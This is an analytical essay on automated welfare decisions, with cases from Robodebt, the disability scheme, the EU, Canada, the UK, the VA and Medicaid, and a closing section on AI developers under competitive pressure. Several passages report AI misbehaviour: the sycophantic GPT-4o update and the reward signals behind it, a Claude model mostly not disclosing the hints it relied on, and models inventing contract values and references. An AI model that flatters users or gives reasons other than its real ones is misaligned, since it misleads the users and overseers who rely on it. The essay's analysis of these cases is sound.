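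Appeals can easily fail to reveal a fault. The government unlawfully cancelled 964 jobseeker payments between 2022 and 2024. If people had appealed at the Robodebt rate of one in 2,000, the tribunal would probably not have seen any of these cases, and Carney notes that it did not detect the problem.

Carney also asks what would have happened if averaging had been just as inaccurate but lawful. Amato would have had no case, and the tribunal would have gone on correcting a few hundred debts. He doubts that anything short of a change of government would have stopped such a scheme. That seems right, and it seriously limits what the courts can do, since parliament could make a bad formula lawful with a short amendment.

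Carney therefore wants a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for harm itself instead of waiting for complaints. He argues that it should not choose which systems to watch by sorting them into high and low risk, because the apportionment error changed each fortnightly payment only slightly and would have looked harmless. He doubts that consulting the public before a launch would work, since governments keep large savings measures secret until budget day. He would prefer them to introduce such a measure as a trial, with the finance department accepting that the savings may shrink.

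In *Australian Social Services Scandals*, a lecture on the same problem, Carney (2026) argues that measures mainly outside the law may do more about systemic injustice than further legal reform.

A regulator could fail in the ways the Ombudsman did. The government would appoint its head and set its budget, and departments could mislead it. In 2025 Australia required agencies and their staff by law to assist the Ombudsman, and widened the office's access to records. Carney doubts this is enough, because in 2017 the office did not use the powers it already had. The same doubt applies to the regulator he proposes, which would need to draw its own samples of decisions and be able to suspend a system without asking a minister.

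The first test of the new tribunal's power to report systemic problems had mixed results. In December 2024, within months of opening, the tribunal referred the apportionment error to the Administrative Review Council, which can inquire into such problems. Three months later, the council decided not to hold an inquiry. An agency that receives a referral from the tribunal's president must tell the council within three months what it has done, but nobody can make the agency fix the problem.

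A narrower rule would close the gap that the government exploited with Robodebt. If the tribunal rejected an agency's general method in, say, five cases, the agency would have 60 days to appeal in public or stop using the method on anyone. Some tribunal members will get the law wrong, and an appeal would give the agency a fair chance to prove that. Carney alone had ruled against averaging five times by the end of 2017, so the government would have had to defend the scheme in public or drop it by early 2018.

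## Safeguards in law and how they have lasted

A rule forcing agencies to appeal or stop would need an Act of Parliament. The Robodebt royal commission recommended considering two reforms specific to automation. Recommendation 17.1 was a single legal framework for automated decisions in government. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain on their websites in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 was to give a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

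The government accepted both in November 2023. By early December 2026 it had neither passed the framework nor set up the body. Meanwhile, parliament had taken a little over three months to pass a government bill that lets computers make discretionary decisions about disability support.

### Three years of considering

Both recommendations asked the government only to "consider" something, so accepting them committed it to very little. The *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2024) lists both as still "ongoing" a year later, but five of the six recommendations on the budget process as implemented. The budget recommendations mostly needed changes to procedures that ministers and officials control, whereas a framework needs legislation and would restrict agencies that may prefer to write their own rules.

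The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. It received 41 submissions and 20 survey responses, which it summarised in *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). Of the 20 people surveyed, 18 thought it very important to be able to ask for a review, and 17 thought it very important that a human could fix an error. Half wanted stricter rules for computers than for people, and nobody wanted looser ones. Twenty volunteers are not a representative sample of the country, but the submissions raised similar concerns. In August 2025 the department was still considering the responses.

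In July 2026 the government named the framework as one of five AI safety priorities and asked the attorney-general to lead it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let humans override high-risk ones and give people a quick review. The Commonwealth Ombudsman would oversee a public register of systems. The bill would also generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to a machine-written summary in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX. The site lists no vote on the bill.

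Kate Chaney argues that without a general law, the government repairs one system at a time. In her announcement of the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she pointed out that the fix promised for aged care assessments covers only "clearly incorrect" cases and does nothing for disability support or unemployment benefits.

The government is unlikely to back her bill. The attorney-general's spokesperson said consultations were continuing so that the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable", according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). This caution is partly justified, because one law would have to suit tax assessments, visas and pensions, and a badly drafted one could disrupt systems that work well. But the government could have started with the parts that need little design, such as telling people when a computer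 has made a decision about them. It was also willing to write automation rules for a single agency without waiting for the general framework.

Recommendation 17.2 has made less visible progress. In November 2026 the government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. A regulator with power over the government's own agencies could do some of what the royal commission wanted. But it would also need to cover fixed-rule software, because Robodebt's averaging was not AI.

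### Automating discretion in the disability scheme

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, and its costs had been growing quickly. The 2026–27 budget relies on new legislation to reduce spending growth by A$37.8 billion over four years, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Ministers expect about 600,000 participants by the end of the decade instead of well over 900,000.

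The government introduced the bill on 14 May 2026. The Senate passed it by 28 votes to 12 on 18 August after a deal between the major parties (InDaily Queensland, *Sweeping NDIS changes get the green light*, 2026). The bill cleared parliament the next day (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*, 2026).

Most of the expected savings come from measures that have little to do with automation, such as tighter eligibility and less money for social activities. But an agency that has to apply new rules to hundreds of thousands of people will probably want to automate as much as it can.

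Under the new law, the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme can let a computer pay or reject claims and approve some support plans. The minister can add other kinds of decision through a legislative instrument, which parliament can disallow. The law expressly covers decisions in which an official would use discretion, make an evaluative judgement or have to be satisfied that a condition is met.

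The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains how a computer is supposed to do this. The chief executive first issues a "standard operating procedure instrument", which works like a decision tree. The answer is always yes if any circumstance on one list is present and always no if any on a second list is present, while a case that fits neither list goes to a person. The circumstances have to be objective enough for a computer to identify. The department's example is a claim for a cheap item of equipment that is on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan.

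That example is sensible, and automating it would get people their equipment sooner. Brennan, Sacher and Santow of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, who are among the bill's main critics, would also let a computer exercise discretion when this clearly benefits the person. They object in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (2026) that the law goes much further. As far as they know, no other Australian law explicitly allows discretionary decisions to be automated. By 2024, 46 provisions, many with no safeguards, already let computers make official decisions.

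A rule based on objective circumstances can still be unfair. Whether a person replied within 28 days is objective, but Robodebt showed what can go wrong when a department draws conclusions from a failure to reply. The stronger protection is the chief executive's duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that each automated action is one a human could lawfully take. The memorandum suggests legal advice and testing as possible steps but does not require either. The minister may specify the steps in an instrument.

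Publishing the procedure should help outsiders spot a bad rule. If the government had published its income-averaging rule, lawyers could have challenged Robodebt in 2015, before it had raised hundreds of thousands of debts. Publication might not have stopped the scheme, since the government kept averaging incomes long after critics understood the method.

### One person with the power to override

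If a computer gets a decision wrong, the chief executive can replace the decision and backdate the correction. Brennan and colleagues point out that the bill stopped the chief executive from delegating this power. Staff who spot a mistake therefore can't use the power themselves, and the chief executive has no duty to consider every request. The government's summaries of its amendments mention no change to this.

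If 1 per cent of participants asked for a correction each year, the chief executive would receive about 7,700 requests, or 34 every working day. Even if staff prepared the files, the chief executive would have to decide a request roughly every 14 minutes while also running the agency. Santow and Sacher, writing for UTS (2026), noted that where a similar power replaced internal review in immigration cases, officials used it only in highly exceptional circumstances.

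The two sides also disagree about ordinary reviews. Brennan and colleagues argued that the original bill appeared to limit internal review, because only the chief executive could replace a computer's decision and existing law stops the chief executive from reviewing their own decisions. The department's August memorandum describes a clause that removes this obstacle and states that existing review rights remain. If that is correct, the government is right on the narrow legal point, and people don't have to depend on the override.

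The new planning process that the scheme will begin using from April 2027, built around a questionnaire called I-CAN, may matter more. Under the plans Brennan and colleagues examined, staff could request a new assessment and a tribunal could order one, but neither could change the budget generated from the answers. The agency said I-CAN was not an automated system because trained assessors would carry out the assessments, but the aged care tool also has trained assessors, and they can't change its results.

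### What parliament added

The government agreed to amendments that add some protections, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and someone independent of the agency and the department must review the changes in 2029. Seven days is hardly enough time to test a system or go to court. The subjects listed for the review include access, outcomes and appeal rights, but not specifically the accuracy of automated decisions.

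Later amendments require the agency to tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a response, and then explain any decision to recover the money. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) also describes a change that will let people offer other evidence if they have not kept a record in the required form. This is a real improvement on the original bill, which, much like the Dutch childcare rules, turned a payment into a debt if the person had not kept the right record.

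Notice alone would not have prevented Robodebt, which also gave people a chance to respond. The new law would be safer if it required the agency to prove a debt when the person did not reply.

### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union passed a general law on AI, the AI Act, in 2024. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. Developers must test and document these systems and design them so that people can oversee and override them. Public bodies must assess how a system will affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it.

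These duties were due to start in August 2026. In July, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for welfare systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it argued that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed, which were late, and that many member states had not yet named authorities to enforce the law. Without standards, a developer could spend heavily on compliance and still guess wrong about what the law required. Civil society groups called the wider package a historic rollback of digital rights. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about the effect on people's rights and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency.

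The Commission's argument is fairly strong for technical requirements such as accuracy testing, but much weaker for a welfare agency's duty to work out whom a system might harm, because that duty needs no engineering standard. Lawmakers could have kept that duty while delaying the technical requirements.

Even when the duties apply, they will not cover some of the kinds of system that caused these scandals. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably have covered the Dutch risk model but not Robodebt or MiDAS. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make the systems they were already using comply.

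### Impact assessments and registers

Canada's federal government has had a directive on automated decisions since 2019. DLA Piper's *How artificial intelligence will change administrative law* (2023) describes it as federal policy, so departments must follow it, but it is not a statute. Before launching a system, a department answers a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and likely effects. The answers determine an impact level from one to four, and the department must publish this assessment. Higher levels require more outside review and fuller explanations, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision.

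Few departments did so at first. The Canadian Press reported in April 2024 that the official collection held only 18 assessments, while a register compiled by university researchers listed 303 government uses of AI. Many of those 303 would not have needed an assessment because they did not make or support decisions about people, so the gap overstates how many assessments were missing. In November 2025 the government published its own broader register of more than 400 systems, after a central office collected the information.

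The UK has a lighter requirement. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public body fills in a form explaining what a tool does, what data it uses and how people oversee it, but does not have to change the tool. The standard began as a voluntary scheme in 2021, and the government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. Departments had still largely failed to fill in the form by January 2025, when the public register held only 33 records, and parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress.

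A completed register entry can also be wrong, as Amsterdam's entry for its welfare fraud model was. Registers are most useful for finding out that a system exists, which still helps a lot when a claimant or journalist would otherwise not know what to ask for.

### Which duties bind

Daly's *Accountable Automated Decision-making* distinguishes legislative requirements, policy obligations and judicial review as ways of holding officials to account. It also matters whether a duty has taken effect and what happens if an agency ignores it. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

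| Safeguard | Kind of duty | What agencies must do now |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: general framework and audit body | Promise to consider reform | Nothing new |
| Australian disability scheme: operating procedure | Legal condition for automating a judgement | Issue it before a computer decides |
| Australian disability scheme: specified "reasonable steps" | Needs an instrument the minister may choose not to make | Follow the general duty until then |
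| EU: duties for high-risk welfare systems | Law with a postponed start | Nothing until December 2027 |
| Canada: impact assessment | Binding internal policy | Complete and publish it before launch |
| UK: transparency record | Mandatory internal policy | Publish a record |
| Australia: Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions | Guidance | Nothing |

The operating procedure is the strongest of these safeguards, although it is part of the law that critics attacked most. Without one, the computer has no power to make the judgement, so a claimant could argue that the decision was invalid, not just that the agency had broken a policy.

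### Delay and paperwork

One of the two main arguments against procedural rules is that they delay systems that would help people. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* records evidence to a Senate inquiry describing automation as a way to make decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent. The computer scientist Anton van den Hengel told the inquiry that a machine's bias is easier to measure and correct than a human's. Amsterdam's experience only partly supports him, because the city could measure its model's bias but its correction did not hold up in the pilot.

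The other argument is that agencies can satisfy procedural rules on paper without making anything safer. Robodebt got through Cabinet with a completed checklist, and a longer checklist probably would not have helped.

The compliance figures support the second argument more than the first. In research published in January 2026, Australia's information commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. None published a policy on its use. Some of the 23 may not have been using their powers, so the other 19 were not necessarily hiding something. Still, if agencies skip a paragraph on a website, disclosure rules are probably not holding back their useful systems. Full impact assessments could be a greater burden, but there is no good public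 evidence of how long they delay a launch.

A better law would place most of its requirements on decisions that hurt people. An agency could automate approvals after a basic check, because a mistaken approval usually costs only money. Before automating refusals, cancellations or debts, it would have to publish the current rule, legal advice that the rule is lawful, and an error rate measured by someone outside the programme. If it did not, the decision would have no legal effect and the person would keep the payment.

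However, a clerical slip could invalidate thousands of correct decisions, which might tempt a government to cancel the rule retrospectively. Giving the agency 30 days to supply a missing document, while payments continue, would reduce that risk. The requirement would also have to be in an Act, because a minister with a savings target could change a policy or a legislative instrument much more easily.

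## What more capable AI changes in public agencies

An agency could publish its rule, get legal advice and measure its error rate, and then replace the rule with a large language model, which can read a person's file, reach a conclusion and write the letter. Researchers disagree about whether technology caused Robodebt, and the answer partly determines whether this change would prevent another one.

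### Bad policy or bad automation

Paul Henman, a sociologist who studies digital government, wrote a 2025 article subtitled "why Robodebt was not a techno-failure", which is listed in his University of Queensland staff profile, *Professor Paul Henman*. The University of Adelaide's *A failure of artificial intelligence* (2021) quotes Anton van den Hengel, a computer scientist who later defended automation before the Senate, as saying that the technology worked very effectively but "was asked to do something daft". In the same article, Peter Whiteford, a professor of public policy, calls the fiasco intentional and not a mistake in design.

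This view has considerable merit. Averaging was unlawful whether a clerk or a computer did it, government lawyers had warned against it before the online system existed, and it continued after the minister restored a manual step.

Clarke and colleagues put more weight on automation. They also blame ministers and senior officials, but conclude that the absence of a human in the process "was alone fatal to the project". They argue that staff make mistakes too, but can notice that something looks odd, feel uncomfortable about it and tell a superior. In *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness*, Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues also treat Robodebt as a case of harmful algorithmic decision-making, and count the agency's own staff among the people Robodebt distressed.

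Some of the best evidence for their side comes from Henman's own earlier paper, *The computer says 'DEBT'* (2017). The paper describes Robodebt as political from the start, but it also records that managers told staff not to step in even when they suspected a debt was wrong. If the tax office and Centrelink had the same employer under two names, the software counted two jobs and doubled the person's income. It also ignored proof of income that Centrelink already held. A government could have adopted averaging without making either of those mistakes.

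Before 2015, staff sometimes caused harm by averaging income manually when the file already held better evidence. But Robodebt sent about as many notices in a week as staff had sent in a year.

The share of people who were cleared also fell. When staff checked discrepancies by hand in 2009–10, they or the people concerned resolved 25.5 per cent of them by showing that the payment had been correct. (Clarke and colleagues at one point treat this figure as the share of people who owed money, which contradicts the Senate passage they quote.) In the early months of the online system, when people had to clear themselves, about 20 per cent did. The department planned 783,000 reviews a year, so a gap of 5.5 percentage points would mean about 43,000 fewer people cleared each year. This estimate is rough because the two groups differed, and it may well be too low, since the online system covered many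 more people and probably flagged more who owed nothing.

A better test would take random samples of debts from before, during and after the months when the online system ran without a manual step, and recalculate them from payslips. If the share of wrong debts was about the same in all three periods, the policy was to blame. If it rose sharply in the middle period, removing the staff caused additional errors.

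Without that test, the most plausible reading is that the debts were unlawful because of the policy, and that automation is why there were so many. Bill Browne takes much the same position in The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026). If that's right, a more capable model won't fix a bad policy, and deploying one could remove the remaining people who might object to it.

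### A fixed rule and a capable model

A capable model would probably have avoided some of Robodebt's errors. It could have read the payslips in the file, worked out that two names belonged to one employer, and noticed that a person had lost her job halfway through the year. Browne points out that even an early version of ChatGPT can spot the flaw in averaging, but this offers limited reassurance because the government's lawyers had already spotted it in 2014.

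No model can work out fortnightly earnings from a yearly total, though a good one would identify the problem and request more evidence. The agency would still decide what happens to people who don't answer, and that decision caused much of the harm in Australia and Michigan.

The model's reasons would also be harder to check against the law. A lawyer can compare the one-line averaging rule with the Act, but a language model doesn't provide a rule like that to check. It can produce plausible legal reasons, but they may not be what led to its answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by slipping hints into questions. When its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach an answer, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Current models may disclose such influences more often, but a person who loses a benefit is entitled to know the real reason for the decision.

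Models are easier to test than officials. An agency can run the same file through a model a thousand times, changing only the person's nationality, and see whether the answer changes. This is a very good way to find discrimination, but it won't reveal whether the agency has told the model to apply an unlawful rule to everybody.

Even simple software could make uncertain results look certain. Robodebt turned a guess into an exact sum of money, and Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* draws the lesson that designers should plan for a complex and uncertain world. A language model can express doubt, which is an improvement, but it can also argue persuasively for a wrong answer. In Tasmania, the state's treasury questioned a hotel developer's claims about how many jobs a project would create. The Point reports that officials elsewhere in the government had judged the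 numbers "reasonable" after using Microsoft's Copilot assistant. It is hard to see how Copilot could have determined that. Officials who receive inconvenient advice can now get a second opinion in seconds, and can rephrase the question if they don't like the answer.

A supplier may update a model and unintentionally change its behaviour, whereas a fixed rule stays the same until somebody rewrites it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. In a benefits office, a change like that might lead a model to accept whatever the claimant wrote or the official hinted at. The agency's measured error rate would then describe a system it no longer used. A contract can fix the version, and the agency can repeat its sample of 400 cases before it accepts a new one. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the agency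 will have to keep paying for tests.

The largest difference may be in staffing. Robodebt automated a calculation and a letter, but people still had to answer the phones. A capable model could answer the phones, write the letters and read the documents. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a book chapter on Australian social services, describes a favourable precedent in which early software at Centrelink guarded against the worst errors while the agency was losing experienced staff. It concludes, "Automation as such has not been the issue." But that software supported officials who still made decisions. An agency that replaces those officials also loses people like Colleen Taylor, who could see that the debts were wrong, and has nobody to take over if it needs to pause the system. If the budget already counts their salaries as savings, rehiring them requires new spending.

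Agencies are sometimes cautious about deploying AI. Australia's disability agency piloted a chatbot called Nadia, meant to learn from conversations with clients, but dropped it because a single wrong decision could disrupt someone's life. Services Australia has looked at using machine learning on fraud and debt, but its work was a "long, long way" from ready for production, according to iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases*.

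### The veterans' contracts tool

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs one of the country's largest health systems. In early 2025 the Trump administration gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and find savings. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, joined the VA with the cost-cutting team DOGE. He quickly wrote a program that used an OpenAI model to classify each contract by whether it was "munchable", meaning the department could do without it.

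ProPublica obtained the code and published its findings in June 2025. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which often left out the details that mattered. The model made up some of the missing facts. It listed more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It also had to judge whether VA staff could do the work, without any information about what those staff did. The program marked more than 2,000 contracts for cancellation.

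ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. It could not establish how many of those the VA would have cancelled anyway. The VA defended the review, and Lavingia said staff had checked his results. He also said he would never recommend running his code and simply following its output.

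A model from late 2026 could read the whole contract and would be much less likely to invent its value. It still couldn't know what the VA's staff were able to do unless somebody told it. Nobody measured the program's error rate first, and better models won't fix that weakness. Even with a 30-day deadline, an experienced contracts officer could have checked 100 of the program's answers in a few days and would have noticed the $34 million figure almost at once.

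### Deloitte's invented references

The Deloitte review of Australia's jobseeker penalties could not assure the government that the system followed the law. After the review came out in August 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic work that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from the judgment in Deanna Amato's case, which had ended income averaging.

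Deloitte reissued the review in October with 127 references instead of 141, and disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, on a system hosted by the department, for part of the work. It did not publicly attribute the errors to the model, although models at the time were well known to invent references. Deloitte refunded about A$98,000 of its roughly A$440,000 fee, according to The Point. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations had not changed.

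The department may be right about that, since the main findings concerned the software and could be checked against the code. But Deloitte's reviewers and the department's officials had all read a report on unlawful automation without noticing that it misquoted the leading case on the subject. An outsider who knew the literature caught the error. References are among the easiest parts of a report to verify, but if an AI system misstated a fact in a claimant's file, only the claimant would be likely to notice, and only if the agency disclosed the file.

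### Checks on phone claims

In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, began running an automated fraud check on all telephone claims. It had first planned to stop people from proving their identity by phone, but backed down after protests. The check may not have been AI in the current sense, but it shows what an agency can learn by counting the results.

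According to an internal document from the following month, obtained by the government technology news site Nextgov/FCW, the check had flagged fewer than 1 per cent of more than 110,000 phone claims, and only two claims seemed likely to be fraudulent. The agency had held every claim for three days to run the check, and retirement claim processing had slowed by 25 per cent.

Finding two likely frauds therefore made claimants wait something like 330,000 days in total, although some of those claims would have sat in a queue anyway. If the check flagged close to 1,100 people, about one flag in 550 was right. Announcing the check may have scared other fraudsters away from the phones, but the agency could have kept most of that deterrent by holding only the claims it flagged. Political leaders had talked a great deal about phone fraud, but the agency could have learned how rare it was by checking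 a random sample of old phone claims before making anyone wait.

### A model that found people to pay

One of the best-measured uses of a learned model in welfare helped people get money. In 2020 the government of Togo wanted to send emergency cash to its poorest citizens during the pandemic, but had no register of them. Researchers working with the government and the charity GiveDirectly used satellite images to find the poorest areas. They then trained a model to estimate each person's poverty from how they used their mobile phone, and checked the estimates against surveys.

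*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022), by Emily Aiken and colleagues, found that the model left out 4 to 21 per cent fewer of the people it was meant to reach than the geographic methods Togo's government had been considering. The model would have left out 9 to 35 per cent more than targeting based on a full social register, which Togo didn't have and couldn't build in time.

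Time pressure doesn't have to rule out testing. The government was under at least as much pressure as the VA, but the researchers still compared the method with what officials would otherwise have done and reported where it did worse. Mistakes also had milder consequences. People the model missed went without new help, which is serious for a poor household, but nobody was charged a false debt or lost a payment they were living on. People without phones could not benefit at all, so even this system needed another way to enroll people.

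### Medicaid work requirements

American states are about to run a much larger test. A law that Congress passed in July 2025 changes Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Many of the adults it covers must show 80 hours a month of work or community service, and states must check their eligibility every six months (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Implementing Costly Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Students can also qualify, and the law exempts several groups, including people who are medically frail. States must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply to Washington, D.C. and 42 states, one of which, Nebraska, began in May 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026).

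Federal budget forecasts already include savings from the requirement, which the Congressional Budget Office estimated at about $326 billion over ten years. It also expected the requirement to leave about 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034. Most of the savings come from people losing coverage, and removing someone by mistake saves as much as removing someone who failed the test. Robodebt's budget had the same defect of counting mistakes as savings.

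Arkansas tried a similar rule in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost coverage within months, before a judge stopped it. In a 2019 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Benjamin Sommers and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of the people it targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Many had not understood the rule or had struggled to report their hours online. In *The Clock is Ticking on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Implementation*, 80million says the main risk is again that the systems will fail to tell who meets the requirement.

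States have had little time to build those systems. KFF's *Challenges with Implementing Work Requirements* reports that they had to start changing them before the federal government had issued clear guidance, with too few staff, and in some cases while also changing food assistance rules in the same software. KFF's *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready* found that some states still hadn't settled their policies in the first three months of 2026. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Need More Time to Prepare for Medicaid Work Requirement* warned that states needed to test their systems months ahead and would almost certainly not be ready to do so.

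Ten companies, including Deloitte, Accenture, Maximus and Optum, have pledged more than $600 million in free and discounted services for Medicaid work rules, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS secures $600M in tech support for Medicaid work rules*. All ten already support state eligibility systems. Congress added $200 million, an average of less than $5 million per state, to its usual funding for these systems. Georgia's experience with its own work requirement, in place since 2023, is discouraging. Its programme spent more than $54 million on administration up to early 2025, twice what it spent on medical care, and almost all of the administrative spending went on changes to the eligibility system, according to GAO figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

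It is still unclear how much AI the states will use. A model could help by reading photographs of payslips, or by searching medical claims for people who are probably too ill to work and should be exempt. In *Assessing the Medicaid Work Requirement Vendor Landscape*, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities says that some loss of coverage is inevitable but that good implementation can reduce it. But better document reading may not be the most valuable improvement.

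Suppose a state covers 500,000 people under these rules, and 475,000 of them meet the requirement or are exempt. The state's records confirm this for 350,000. The other 150,000 have to send proof, including 125,000 who are eligible. If one in five of those eligible people doesn't reply in time, 25,000 of them lose their insurance, which equals the number who don't meet the requirement. If an AI tool then misreads the documents of 2 per cent of the 100,000 who do reply, another 2,000 lose theirs. A perfect document reader would keep those 2,000 people insured, while matching records well enough to confirm another 50,000 eligible people automatically would keep more than 10,000 insured.

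Record matching risks repeating the income-averaging error of Australia's Robodebt scheme. A person can meet the US Medicaid work requirement by earning at least $580 in a month, but state wage records usually give only quarterly totals. A cook who earned $1,200 in March and nothing in January or February averages $400 a month and would appear to fail, even if March was the month that counted. The law lets seasonal workers average their income over six months, which can only help them. States could likewise use averages to confirm that anyone qualifies, but never to remove people.

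When a state can't confirm that someone qualifies, it must send a notice and keep the person insured for 30 days. This is much better than cutting people off first, as HMRC did, but the state then treats anyone who hasn't replied as having failed to qualify. A model that could phone people, explain the notice in their own language and help them find the right document might do more good than one that assessed the replies.

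States have some choice in how they carry out federal requirements. When the federal government required them to electronically verify the hours worked by carers for disabled people, Arkansas adopted an inflexible app that could record a breach if a carer left the property on an errand. Virginia used exemptions that Arkansas had neglected, according to *The Automated Welfare State*. The new law also allows the federal health secretary to give a state until the end of 2028 to comply if it is making a good-faith effort. A state with an untested system could ask for that extension, run its matching without removing anyone, and phone a random sample of 400 people it would have cut off.

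## AI developers under competitive pressure

A state that isn't ready for Medicaid's work requirements can ask the federal government for more time. An AI company doesn't need permission to delay, but its competitors may overtake it if it does. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

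The welfare pattern has fairly close equivalents at AI developers. A release date or revenue plan takes the place of the savings target. A tester who thinks a new model is behaving oddly is in much the same position as the lawyers who doubted income averaging. Investors' expectations work a little like booked savings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised US$81 billion in its stock market debut in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Its new shareholders were paying partly for revenue from models it had not yet trained.

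### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a good test of the comparison. The company withdrew the update because it had made the model too agreeable, and published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after releasing it. The sycophancy included flattery, but the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

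OpenAI trains such a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

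The company's standard test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked to the model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the testers were more worried about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test before release measured it.

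OpenAI decided not to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The user trial was a poor check for this fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then measured whether users approved. Testing the Dutch risk model on old files had much the same problem. The testers' unease was vague, but it was valuable because it did not depend on what users liked.

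OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline or a competitor, so it is weak evidence that pressure caused the release. It does show that a developer can override a warning because of encouraging numbers, even without an obvious deadline. The account is also the company's own, and nobody has compelled OpenAI to hand over its emails, as the royal commission compelled the government to do over Robodebt.

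OpenAI reversed its decision within five days, while the Australian government kept averaging incomes under Robodebt for almost three years after the complaints of January 2017. OpenAI's previous version was ready to use, and no budget depended on the new one. Competition may also have helped, because annoyed users could switch to another chatbot, whereas welfare recipients had no alternative to Centrelink. But competition gives a company much less reason to fix a fault that its users enjoy or that harms people other than its users.

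Speed mattered because ChatGPT had so many users, about 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A mistake lasting a few days could reach far more people than Robodebt did in four years, although the sycophantic update did most users little harm.

Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early. Its most important promise was to block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence was subjective and user trials looked good. That promise would have covered the April update, but it set no threshold and left the decision with OpenAI. Under a firmer rule, if two expert testers objected to a release, OpenAI would have to hold it until someone had tested for the problem they described. This might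 have delayed the GPT-4o update by a week or two.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which tests it must run and which protections it must have in place before it trains or releases a model. The company writes the rules before it knows how much a delay would cost. This timing is also the main advantage of a stop condition.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* prohibits deploying a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At a "Critical" level, the company must also have protections in place during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, but its recommendations are not binding.

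When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

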